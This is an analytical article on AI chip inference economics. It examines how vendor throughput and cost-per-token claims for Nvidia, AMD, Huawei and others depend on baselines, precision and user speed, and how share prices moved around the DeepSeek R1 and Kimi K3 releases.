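Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour. At 2,000 tokens per second, it produces 7.2 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.42 per million. At 500 tokens per second, it produces 1.8 million an hour, and the cost rises to $1.67 per million. At the two ends of SemiAnalysis's example, the same hardware would produce a million tokens for $0.14 or $4.17.

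The hourly cost is also an assumption. SemiAnalysis uses figures between $0.68 and $3.61 per chip per hour for a very large cloud company that owns its hardware, while customers who rent by the hour can pay much more. Some published "costs" leave out the price. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* calculates a relative token cost as one divided by throughput, and notes that this is not an official MLPerf metric. That works for comparing a single system before and after a software update, but it would be misleading for two chips with different prices.

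Cost figures also depend on which tokens a test counts. InferenceX often reports "total" tokens, which include the prompt. In a standard test with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the cost per total token is one-ninth of the cost per output token.

### MLPerf results on DeepSeek-R1

The latest MLPerf inference round, version 6.1, came out in September 2026. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips came first on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline test and the server test, in which requests arrive over time and the system has to answer within set limits.

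AMD's win is less impressive than it sounds because its cluster had more chips than the 288 Nvidia used to test its GB300 and GB200 systems. AMD could win on total speed with as little as 57 percent of Nvidia's speed per chip. AMD had not entered the R1 test in April's round, version 6.0, but a representative said the company intended to do so later, according to taekim in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The September result still shows that AMD's chips can serve a large mixture-of-experts model at scale.

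Vera Rubin made its first appearance in the same round. With 72 chips, it was 95 percent faster than GB300.

### How a multiple grows

Choosing an older baseline is the easiest way to get a bigger number. These are the R1 results for GB300 from September 2025, in tokens per second per chip. The GB200 figures divide Wccftech's totals by 72:

| Test | Hopper | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 vs Hopper | GB300 vs GB200 |
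|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1,253 | 4,024 | 5,842 | 4.7 | 1.45 |
| Server | 556 | 2,327 | 2,907 | 5.2 | 1.25 |

Nvidia advertised the gains of 4.7 and 5.2 times. They are correct for someone replacing Hopper chips but a poor measure of progress over the previous year.

The Hopper baseline also looks low. MLCommons had not verified it, and DeepSeek reported that its own service averaged about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip on the same generation of hardware in February 2025. That is nearly twice the 556 in Nvidia's server test. With DeepSeek's figure as the baseline, GB300's advantage would shrink from 5.2 times to 2.7. This is only a rough check, because the workloads differ and DeepSeek's service used a cache.

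Precision also affects the comparison. Nvidia used NVFP4, its 4-bit number format, in all its R1 entries that round. Hopper has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so part of the gain over Hopper comes from rounding the model more coarsely. That is a real advantage if the answers stay as good, but it means the results compare chips and number formats together. The format can have a large effect. When SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program for serving one user very quickly, with Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in 8-bit precision, it was 1.9 times as fast as the best conventional 4-bit result and 3 times as fast as the best conventional 8-bit result.

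Software can improve a chip's results as much as a new chip does. In April 2026, Nvidia reported that GB300 served R1 up to 2.7 times as fast as at its debut six months earlier, on the same hardware and power. At $3 an hour, that would cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.29 to $0.11. HardverFokusz.hu reports further software gains of up to 1.6 times by September. If both gains applied to the same test, Rubin's advantage would be 1.95 times over GB300's latest results but more than 8 times over its first.

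Performance improves even faster when a model is new. SemiAnalysis recorded a 100-fold improvement for DeepSeek V4 in 26 days. Engineers may never optimize a new model for an old chip, however. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* finds that Hopper, which served R1 well for years, runs K3 poorly, partly because nobody has written the tuned code it needs.

The speed per user has the largest effect of all. Call the top speeds of an old and a new chip $s_{\text{old}}$ and $s_{\text{new}}$. By the formula for throughput, the new chip's advantage at speed $s$ is

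$$\frac{X_{\text{new}}}{X_{\text{old}}} = \frac{b_{\text{old}}}{b_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{1 - s/s_{\text{new}}}{1 - s/s_{\text{old}}}$$

A hypothetical new chip that is exactly twice as good in both respects would need half as much extra time for each conversation added to a batch. Its top speed would be 120 tokens per second per user, up from 60.

| Speed per user | New chip's advantage in throughput |
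|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 7.0 |
| 55 | 13 |
| 58 | 31 |

The new chip's gain over the old one has no upper limit, because the old chip's throughput approaches zero as it nears its top speed. A vendor can therefore honestly report a twofold or a thirtyfold gain for the same pair of chips.

### Nvidia's tenfold claim for Kimi K3

In November 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that Vera Rubin had more than ten times GB300's throughput per kilowatt on Kimi K3. The claim comes from MLPerf Endpoints, which replays the work of coding and office agents. Its conversations are long, with a median of about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response and 200,000 by the 300th. Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second to the average user. A footnote gives the details, and the last two rows follow from it:

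| | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 | 0.67 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 | 21 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 | 19 |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 | 0.90 |
| Wait for first token (90th percentile) | 2.3 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 2.0 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW | 1.7 |
| Tokens per second per kW | 36.8 | 410.5 | 11.1 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 46 | 1,294 | 28 |

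GB300 handled one request per chip, while Rubin handled 32. The required speed was near GB300's limit, where it gets almost no benefit from batching requests. At a lower required speed, GB300 could have served more users at once, and Rubin's advantage would probably have been smaller.

The two systems also ran at slightly different speeds. GB300 delivered 56.2 tokens per second to each user, more than the test required, which lowered its throughput. If its throughput changes with speed as steeply as in SemiAnalysis's example, slowing it to Rubin's 50.4 would raise its throughput by about 17 percent. Rubin's lead would then fall from 11.1 times to about 9.5, below the headline's "over 10x". This correction is approximate because SemiAnalysis's example uses a different configuration, but it shows that the headline depends on which points Nvidia compared.

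Nvidia compared the chips per kilowatt, though a per-chip comparison would have flattered Rubin more, giving it a 28-fold lead. The gain per kilowatt is much smaller because each Rubin chip had 3.15 kilowatts available, compared with 1.25 for GB300.

Neither unit includes the price. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达震撼首测Vera Rubin，DeepSeek吞吐暴涨30倍！* reports that a Rubin rack costs roughly twice as much as a GB300 rack. If a GB300 chip costs $3 an hour and a Rubin chip $6, a million tokens in this test cost $18.10 on GB300 and $1.29 on Rubin, still a 14-fold saving. But with the 95 percent gain in September's MLPerf round, a doubled price would cancel the saving.

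The requirement of 50 tokens per second falls between two speeds that customers have paid for. Moonshot's own service delivered K3 at 33 tokens per second in July, and K3.1 Pro at 77. Customers who need agents to run at 50 tokens per second could see much of the claimed gain, while those who process documents overnight should expect a smaller one.

The Rubin result was provisional, and MLCommons had verified only the GB300 figure. The footnote doesn't give software versions. Nvidia reported gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across the suite's three models, so K3's gain was at the top of the range. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin was at most twice as fast per chip as GB300 in MLPerf's training tests, published the same day as the claim.

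### Thirty times on DeepSeek V4-Pro

Nvidia had made a bigger claim in August. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) claimed that on DeepSeek V4-Pro, Rubin had up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt and a cost per token up to 35 times lower. The workload came from AgentX, a new part of InferenceX released the same day (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). AgentX replays recorded sessions from Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens, most of which a good server can read from its cache. Nvidia ran the test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

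If a Rubin rack costs twice as much, a 35-fold saving means it produced about 70 times as many tokens as a GB300 rack. A gap that wide is hard to explain unless the old system was close to its top speed. The words "up to" mean that Nvidia was quoting the best point on the curve.

Gains measured at their best points also can't simply be multiplied together. 华尔街见闻 multiplies a 30-fold gain from H200 to GB300 by another 30-fold gain from GB300 to Rubin to get 900. Nvidia's figure for the earlier step was 15 times per megawatt on V4-Pro, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026), which would make the product 450. Even that is valid only if both gains occur at the same speed per user, and H200 probably can't reach a speed that GB300 can barely reach.

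The gain over Hopper was far smaller on a simpler workload. SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's B200 with the H200 on Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, using 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and found that the B200 delivered at most 2.95 times as much performance per dollar. Both chips used a 4-bit format in this test, so the H200 was not slowed by larger weights. The 15-fold claim covers a different product and uses a different unit, but a buyer moving from the H200 to Blackwell chips could reasonably have expected either gain.

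### AMD's counterclaims

AMD bases its case on price. In July, Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) compared AMD and Nvidia servers with eight chips each. Both ran Kimi K2.6 with vLLM, an open-source serving program. TensorWave, a cloud company that specialises in AMD hardware, supplied the AMD chips.

The AMD server ran Kimi at 0.86 times the B200's speed at low and moderate loads, and was faster at high loads. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) gives average on-demand prices of $4.71 for AMD's chip and $7.80 for Nvidia's, so AMD's is 40 percent cheaper. At those prices, AMD's chip would match the B200's cost per token at 60 percent of its speed. At 0.86 times the speed, its cost per token would be 30 percent lower.

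AMD's advantage depends on rental prices and on the size of the server. The largest buyers own their chips, and for them the cost gap between AMD and Nvidia may be narrower than the gap in on-demand prices. An eight-chip comparison also leaves out Nvidia's 72-chip racks, its best product for large mixture-of-experts models. The Decoder pointed out that in the April MLPerf round, AMD also compared its chips with eight-chip Nvidia servers, while Nvidia promoted results from 288 chips.

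The best independent evidence for AMD is SemiAnalysis's test of Kimi K3 on AgentX. With AMD's own serving software, the MI355X beat the GB300 rack on performance per dollar at some speeds. K3 is the kind of model that should favour Nvidia's rack, so even this partial win is a good result for AMD and suggests that customers with suitable workloads have a real alternative.

### Cerebras, Groq and one very fast user

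Cerebras and Groq design chips for the other end of the curve, where one user gets text extremely quickly. Their chips keep data in on-chip memory. According to SemiAnalysis, a Cerebras processor can read its memory at 21,000 terabytes per second, compared with 64 for a server with eight B200s. But that memory holds only 44 gigabytes. K3's released weights alone would fill 36 Cerebras processors, and conversations would need additional memory.

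Vendors often choose smaller models for these demonstrations. When Nvidia announced that its Groq 3 LPX system was in full production, the headline speed was 3,400 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B, according to 华尔街见闻. Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many parameters, so the result doesn't indicate how fast the system would run it.

GLM is a better test of whether customers need such chips at all. With TileRT, eight ordinary B200s ran GLM-5.1 for a single user at 340 tokens per second with an 8,000-token prompt, and at 494 with a 1,000-token prompt. Each token requires reading 42 gigabytes of active weights, so the server's memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. Much of the lost time normally goes to starting and stopping thousands of small programs on the chip, which TileRT replaces with one that keeps running.

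In August, TileRT was expensive to run because it could serve only one request at a time on each eight-chip server, but Z.ai and Xiaomi already used it for premium fast services. When demand for the fast service drops, an operator can move GPUs back to ordinary work, whereas specialised chips get less use and are therefore a riskier purchase.

### Huawei's results

Huawei's throughput of 2,400 output tokens per second per chip is competitive with Nvidia's Hopper generation. DeepSeek's figures for its H800 servers come to 1,850 per chip when generating text, and the LMSYS test on H100s reached 2,785. However, Huawei reported the maximum for its machine, while DeepSeek reported an average for a working service.

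Each user got a slow 20 tokens per second. Huawei got the same throughput from a larger system of 768 dies that separated attention from the experts, so its result did not depend on one layout. An earlier paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), has a section on how well the machine's design fits DeepSeek's models.

An Ascend chip with that throughput would have to cost no more than $1.73 an hour to match the $0.20 per million output tokens that LMSYS calculated for rented H100s. Whether Huawei is cheaper therefore depends on the chip's hourly cost as well as its throughput. The throughput shows that Chinese labs could serve a model of R1's size without Nvidia chips, if they could get enough of Huawei's.

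Software is harder to measure. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of mixture-of-experts models on Ascend, found that the Ascend version of vLLM is a separate program that replaces large parts of the original. It supports only some of the features available on Nvidia hardware, and these vary by version. Huawei's engineers can tune one model until it runs well, but a customer who switches to a new model every few weeks may get much worse results than the published ones.

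### From a benchmark to a sales forecast

An analyst who knows how many tokens the world will use can turn throughput into chips:

$$\text{chips needed} = \frac{\text{tokens per second demanded}}{\text{throughput per chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

A trillion tokens a day is about 11.6 million per second. Producing them takes about 5,800 chips if each runs at 2,000 tokens per second all day, or about 23,000 if each runs at 500. At 50 percent utilisation, meaning that chips average half their tested throughput over the day, both numbers double. Throughput per chip is lower for fast coding agents than for bulk processing, so an analyst who applies a vendor's bulk-processing result to those agents will forecast far too few sales.

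Nvidia recommends a different calculation, based on electricity. It argues that data centres run short of power before they run short of customers, so they will choose the chips that earn the most per megawatt. Nvidia vice-president Ian Buck called tokens per megawatt the only key metric, according to Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck*. Buck also said the best way to cut the cost of a token is to make each generation of GPUs 10 to 30 times faster, rather than to make GPUs cheaper.

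The K3 results make a persuasive case for Rubin. Running all year at the tested rate, a megawatt of Rubin would produce 12.9 trillion tokens, and a megawatt of GB300 would produce 1.2 trillion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, Rubin would bring in $12.9 million a year and GB300 $1.2 million. That difference would easily justify paying twice as much for a rack.

But the calculation assumes that the price of a token would stay the same even if every data centre could make ten times as many. It also uses a speed at which the old chip is very inefficient. In the K3 test, each Rubin chip had 2.5 times as much power as each GB300. With that much power and the 95 percent gain from MLPerf's September round, Rubin would produce fewer tokens per megawatt than GB300. That is probably too pessimistic, because the two tests used different hardware setups. Still, a forecast needs an average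 over the work customers actually do, and vendors mostly publish their best results.

Nvidia's answer to the worry that faster chips will reduce demand is that agents use more tokens. Koparkar cites OpenRouter data showing that they use 15 times as many as a simple chat request. But with the 30-fold gain per megawatt, an agent's job on Rubin would take half as much power as a chat on GB300. That comparison overstates the power GB300 needs for a chat, because GB300 handles short chats much better than long agent sessions. It still shows that the move from chat to agents is not enough by itself to sustain demand, and that the number of jobs has to grow too.

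Power limits don't determine the number of chips either. Nvidia says its power-management software lets an operator install up to 40 percent more GPUs per megawatt. If customers adopt it widely, GPU sales could rise without any new electricity supply.

SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks chips, also sells estimates of quarterly chip shipments and promotes them in its benchmark articles. On the project page in its code repository, it thanks Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Ian Buck for access to a GB200 rack and B200 chips. Cloud companies lend it hardware as well. The benchmark's code is public, so a biased result would be fairly easy to catch. Investors have more reason to be careful with claims like the 30-fold one, which was based on a run of SemiAnalysis's workload that SemiAnalysis had not yet checked.

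### The open letter

Nvidia has benchmarked open models and also defended them in Washington. On 24 July 2026, Huang shared a three-page letter in his first post on X, signed by 25 companies including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face. The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. It does not mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek.

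In its letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia argues that open weights let startups and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". It says they also keep customers from depending on a single supplier and let outside researchers find a model's weaknesses. Nvidia concedes that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. It asks the government to avoid premature restrictions, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

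OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, and Tom's Hardware notes that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. But opposition to a ban went beyond the signatories. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, asked about one the day before, said "having more models is a good thing".

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Open models also spread that demand among more buyers. Google can run its closed models on chips it designs itself, but a startup or regional hosting company that downloads Kimi K3 usually has to buy or rent chips from another company. If granted, the letter's request for more computing for startups and researchers would probably increase chip sales too.

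This position carries risks for Nvidia. Open weights put pressure on the closed labs that buy its chips, and they make it easier for customers to switch away from Nvidia, because AMD and Huawei can tune their software for the same models. The letter says that open weights create competition among chips. Nvidia evidently expects to win most of that competition, or thinks that a larger market would make up for a smaller share.

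## How share prices moved when the models came out

The main American share indices fell by almost the same amount around the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent the first time and 4.6 percent the second. One explanation is that investors took R1 as bad news for chip sales and K3 as bad news mainly for rival labs. But there was a lot of other news both times, and the fall in Nvidia's shares around K3's release in July 2026 was no larger than expected given the fall in technology shares.

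A share price depends on profits over many years. In the simplest model, it equals

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[\text{profit}_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $E$ means the expected value and $r$ is the yearly return that investors demand. Suppose four fifths of Nvidia's value comes from profits more than two years away. A 12 percent fall in the price could then mean that investors had cut their forecasts of those distant profits by 15 percent and left the next two years unchanged. They might also have changed no forecast at all and simply demanded a higher return for the risk. Nvidia's sales can therefore keep rising after such a fall without proving that the sellers were wrong.

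### Two releases, different losers

Taboga measures each reaction over an event window, from the closing price on its first day to the closing price on its last. The window for R1 spans a weekend and contains only one day of trading, Monday 27 January 2025. The window for K3 contains two. These are some of the changes, in percent:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
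| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| MiniMax | not yet trading | −17.1 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not yet trading | −35.1 |

When DeepSeek's R1 moved share prices in January 2025, the companies that supply computing lost the most. Nvidia's market value fell by about $600 billion in a day, while Amazon and Meta, which buy its chips, rose slightly (Fortune, 2025). Most American shares rose that Monday, and the Dow Jones index gained 0.7 percent, according to the Milwaukee Independent. Taboga interprets R1 as news about how much computing AI needs. If a lab could train a near-frontier model for the few million dollars DeepSeek had reported, analysts' forecasts of chip purchases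 were too high.

K3 came with no such claim, and its price was close to those of its American rivals. On Taboga's reading, investors learned in July 2026 that one more lab could sell a near-frontier model at existing prices. That was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had few other businesses. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models, but they have many other businesses. Tencent's shares fell 1.3 percent and Xiaomi's rose 3.9 percent.

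The contrast between the reactions to R1 and K3 is less clear than it looks. Zhipu and MiniMax were not listed in January 2025, so R1 might have hit their shares just as hard if they had been. Investors were also still worried about chips in July 2026. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports fears that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive computing. Investors may therefore have reacted to K3 as news about both model suppliers and chip demand, but share prices can't show how much each mattered.

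The evidence on the two leading American labs is weaker still, because neither had listed shares at the time. Taboga uses futures on their expected share prices, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. These fell 1.8 percent for Anthropic and 5.0 percent for OpenAI. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* quotes an estimate from Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, that K3 had reduced the two labs' combined valuation by $314 billion. For both estimates to be right, the labs would have to have been worth at least $6.3 trillion together, because $314 billion is 5 percent of that and neither lab's futures fell by more than 5 percent.

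The R1 crash also came oddly late. DeepSeek had published its training cost in the V3 report on 27 December 2024 and released R1 on 20 January, but Nvidia's record loss came a week after that release, once DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's download chart. Taboga places the window where market commentators say the reaction happened, which is reasonable but makes the window almost certain to contain a large fall. An analyst who had decided in advance to measure the release day and the day after would have missed the crash.

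### Allowing for the market

Taboga's figures are raw returns. If all technology shares fall on the same day, some of Nvidia's loss has nothing to do with Nvidia. Event studies usually deal with this by calculating an abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the one that the market's movement would predict:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

$R$ is the share's return and $R_m$ is the return on a market index. $\alpha$ is the share's average return when the index is flat, which is tiny over a day or two. $\beta$ is the share's usual sensitivity to the index, so a share with a $\beta$ of 1.7 typically falls 1.7 percent when the index falls 1 percent.

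Analysts estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from earlier returns. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), for example, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each model release. Stopping about six weeks early keeps rumours about the release from affecting the estimate. Taboga does not estimate a $\beta$ for Nvidia, so the calculation here assumes a value of 1.7, with $\alpha$ at zero and the Nasdaq 100 as the market:

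$$AR_{\text{R1}} = -17.0 - 1.7 \times (-3.0) = -11.9$$

$$AR_{\text{K3}} = -4.6 - 1.7 \times (-3.1) \approx +0.7$$

Nvidia's loss in the R1 window stays near 12 percentage points, and its loss in the K3 window disappears. The assumed $\beta$ affects the exact numbers but not the contrast:

| Assumed β | Nvidia's abnormal return, R1 | Nvidia's abnormal return, K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −14.0 | −1.5 |
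| 1.5 | −12.5 | about 0 |
| 1.7 | −11.9 | +0.7 |
| 2.0 | −11.0 | +1.6 |
| 2.5 | −9.5 | +3.2 |

Shares also beat or trail the market every day for no obvious reason. If Nvidia's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2.5 points on an ordinary day, which is also an assumption, the R1 loss is almost five times that size. A gain of 0.7 points over two days is well within ordinary variation. Zhipu's loss remains large under any plausible adjustment, since even a $\beta$ of 3 would leave it at about 26 points.

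The choice of index matters more than the choice of $\beta$. Nvidia is a large part of the Nasdaq 100, so its fall pulled the index down. If Nvidia made up 8 percent of the index in January 2025, it accounted for about 1.4 points of the index's 3.0-point fall, and the other companies fell by 1.8 percent on average. Measured against those companies, Nvidia's abnormal loss would be about 14 points.

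In July, the problem is the opposite. Many companies in the Nasdaq 100 depend on AI, so if K3 lowered the value of them all, subtracting the index's fall removes part of the effect. The S&P 500 depends less on technology and fell 1.5 percent. If we use it as the market and keep the same $\beta$, Nvidia fell about 2 percentage points more than expected. The safest conclusion is that K3 didn't hurt Nvidia more than it hurt other technology companies, though it may have hurt them all.

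### The week of Kimi K3

Chip shares were already falling when K3 arrived. Nine days earlier, on 7 July, *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (Stonor, 2026) reported a sell-off after Samsung's value had more than doubled since January and Micron's had more than tripled. The strategist James Thorne said that "earnings stop impressing because perfection was already priced in".

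Daily figures help to separate this slide from the reaction to K3. Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf, in *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades*, report that the Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 1.6 percent on Friday 17 July and about 10 percent over the week. Combining these figures with the 5.8 percent fall in Taboga's window gives the rest:

| Period | Change in the chip index |
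|---|---|
| Monday to Wednesday, 13–15 July | about −4.5% |
| Thursday 16 July | about −4.3% |
| Friday 17 July | −1.6% |

Almost half of the week's fall came before K3's announcement. The index was about 15 percent below its late-June peak by Wednesday evening and just over 20 percent below it by the end of the week.

Thursday's fall may not have been a reaction to K3. Moonshot's announcement is dated 16 July, but *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) dates it to Friday. Both could be right, because Beijing is 12 hours ahead of New York in summer. If the news came after Thursday's close in New York, only Friday's 1.6 percent move could have been a reaction to it.

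The Edge Singapore blamed Moonshot for Friday's sell-off in a report written soon after the market opened, when the chip index was down 3.9 percent. The index recovered more than half of that loss by the close. Cherian and colleagues describe investors asking whether the AI boom had relied on too much borrowed money, and the war between the United States and Iran escalated again that week, which unsettled markets. Companies were also reporting earnings in both windows. Taboga points out that such news could have hidden part of the reaction as easily as exaggerated it, so the models' effect could have been larger than the raw falls.

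### Studies with more companies and more releases

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) is a more careful study of R1. It adds up abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025, using a three-factor model that adjusts for the market, company size, and whether shares are cheap or expensive. The suppliers in the study are seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, and every listed American company in the computer and electronic-equipment industries. Their abnormal returns averaged -4.6 percent, which is statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Suppliers that had discussed generative AI on earlier earnings calls lost more.

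Shares in potential users of AI gained. Companies outside the supply chain that had mentioned generative AI on their calls did 1.2 percent better than those that hadn't. Zhao values this gain at $200.4 billion across 733 companies, about a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which have the most to gain from a cheap model they can run themselves. The gain did not reverse over the following month.

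These results support the idea that R1 changed expectations about computing in particular, since a general panic about technology would not have raised the shares of companies likely to use AI. But they also suggest that investors expected companies to use more AI, which should help chip sales. Chip shares fell anyway, so investors must have thought that the drop in computing per task would outweigh the extra use, or that chipmakers would earn less on each sale.

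A study of one event can't completely rule out other causes, however many companies it covers, because other news that week could have affected them all. Zhao tries to address this by comparing companies that had discussed tariffs on their earnings calls with those that hadn't. Tariffs were a major topic after President Trump's inauguration, which took place the day R1 was released. The two groups' returns did not differ significantly. A similar test on the six trading days before the event also found no significant difference.

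Averaging over many releases tends to cancel out unrelated news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* covers 29 releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. From the day before a release to the day after, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by an average of 1.1 percentage points, after adjusting for the market. For 36 releases by other developers, the difference was only 0.3 points. A new frontier model is normally mildly good news for AI shares, so the crash after R1 was a rare exception.

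Open models may affect markets differently from closed ones. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compares 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical open release and fell by about as much around a closed one. One possible explanation is that open models lead companies to borrow for their own computing systems, which would help chip sales. Whether an open model was Chinese made no meaningful difference to bond yields. American AI shares may also do worse around open releases, but Björkegren considers the share-price results too noisy to support much confidence.

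This method is getting harder to use because models now come out so often. Björkegren looks at 15 trading days on either side of each release, or 31 counting the release day. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were releasing a model every 51 days, or about 36 trading days. With Google and the Chinese labs included, almost every trading day falls close to some release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the fall of 5 November

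K3.1 Pro is a second test of the idea that a new Moonshot model is mainly bad news for its Chinese rivals. Moonshot announced it in late October 2026, and IT-Times' *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reports that shares in MiniMax and Z.ai fell sharply the following Monday, as they had after K3. The launches were three months apart, so it is hard to attribute both falls to a war or an earnings season.

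The reaction among chip shares is much harder to identify. American technology shares fell sharply at the end of that week, with the Nasdaq down more than 3.5 percent on 30 October. But Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, attributes the fall to worries about the cost of AI and whether the spending would pay off. The Nasdaq had also peaked on 6 October, more than two weeks before the model was announced.

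The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, the day after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the fall to other causes and doesn't mention Moonshot. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors feared that this would delay the building of data centres. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to borrow. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also links the fall to voters' rejection of data centres two days earlier.

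Investors had also known for almost two weeks when the weights would be released. Moonshot had announced the date with the model, as *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported on 24 October. A release on schedule should move prices very little.

Using abnormal returns would not have prevented the mistake. During trading on 5 November, Reuters reported the Nasdaq 100 down 5.9 percent, Nvidia down 9 percent and AMD down 15 percent. A $\beta$ of 1.7 implies a fall of about 10 percent for both chipmakers, so Nvidia did 1 point better than expected and AMD 5 points worse. An automatic event study could therefore have attributed a 5 percent loss for AMD's shareholders to Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The formula removes the market's average movement, but the fear of delayed data centres hit some companies much harder than the average.

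### What analysts expected of chip demand

The crash of January 2025 brought immediate warnings about chip demand. On 27 January, Fortune (2025) quoted Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée, who said that a cheap model like DeepSeek's could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain". A handful of large cloud companies paid for most of that supply chain, so a change of mind by any of them would matter a great deal. A day later, Fortune said that DeepSeek's disruption of the AI boom might be only temporary.

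In July 2026, *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* collected conflicting views on K3 from several investment firms:

| Analyst | Firm | View after Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Tan | Allspring | Chinese open models will need more computing, especially networking and memory |
| Stanley Tang | Sumitomo Mitsui DS | Popular models like Kimi are unlikely to reduce overall chip demand, because they could spread the use of agents |
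| Charu Chanana | Saxo | A cheaper open model lowers the cost of building applications and could speed up adoption |
| Malik Ahmed Khan | Morningstar | American companies won't adopt Chinese open models to save money |
| Mark Malek | Siebert | Every free frontier-grade model weakens the case that AI spending will pay off |

Tan and Tang made the usual argument that cheaper AI leads to more use. K3 also needs far more memory than earlier models, and Tang thought memory makers were in the best position among chip companies. Investors in China seem to have agreed that computing would benefit. Shares in the foundry SMIC rose as much as 5.4 percent in Shanghai on the Monday after the launch.

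Khan was defending Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, whose shares had fallen on fears that customers would switch to open models. His prediction was doubtful when he made it. Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek the month before, and InternetUA reports that DoorDash was using Moonshot's models for less demanding work. His point about government agencies and their suppliers was stronger, because a Chinese model is a political risk for them even when it runs on American servers.

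Ling's warning implied that cloud companies might buy fewer chips than planned, which would show up in chipmakers' sales fairly soon. Malek raised a different concern. He described investors in Asia as "pricing in doubt about whether AI capex will ever pay off" (capex is capital spending on things like data centres and chips). That doubt could prove right even if cloud companies bought every chip they had planned to, because they may not learn for years whether their customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

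## What happened to demand for chips

Chip sales rose after cheap Chinese models appeared. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in early 2025 to $115.8 billion in autumn 2026. This disproves the forecast of falling sales that many investors acted on in January 2025, but it doesn't show that cheap models caused the growth. Estimates of how buyers respond to prices suggest that cheaper tokens alone would probably not have raised total demand for computing, at least in the short run.

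### When cheaper tokens need more chips

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find many new uses for cheap steam power. People who expect cheap AI to increase demand for chips apply the same idea, now known as the Jevons paradox. Others expect a model that needs a tenth of the computing to need a tenth of the chips.

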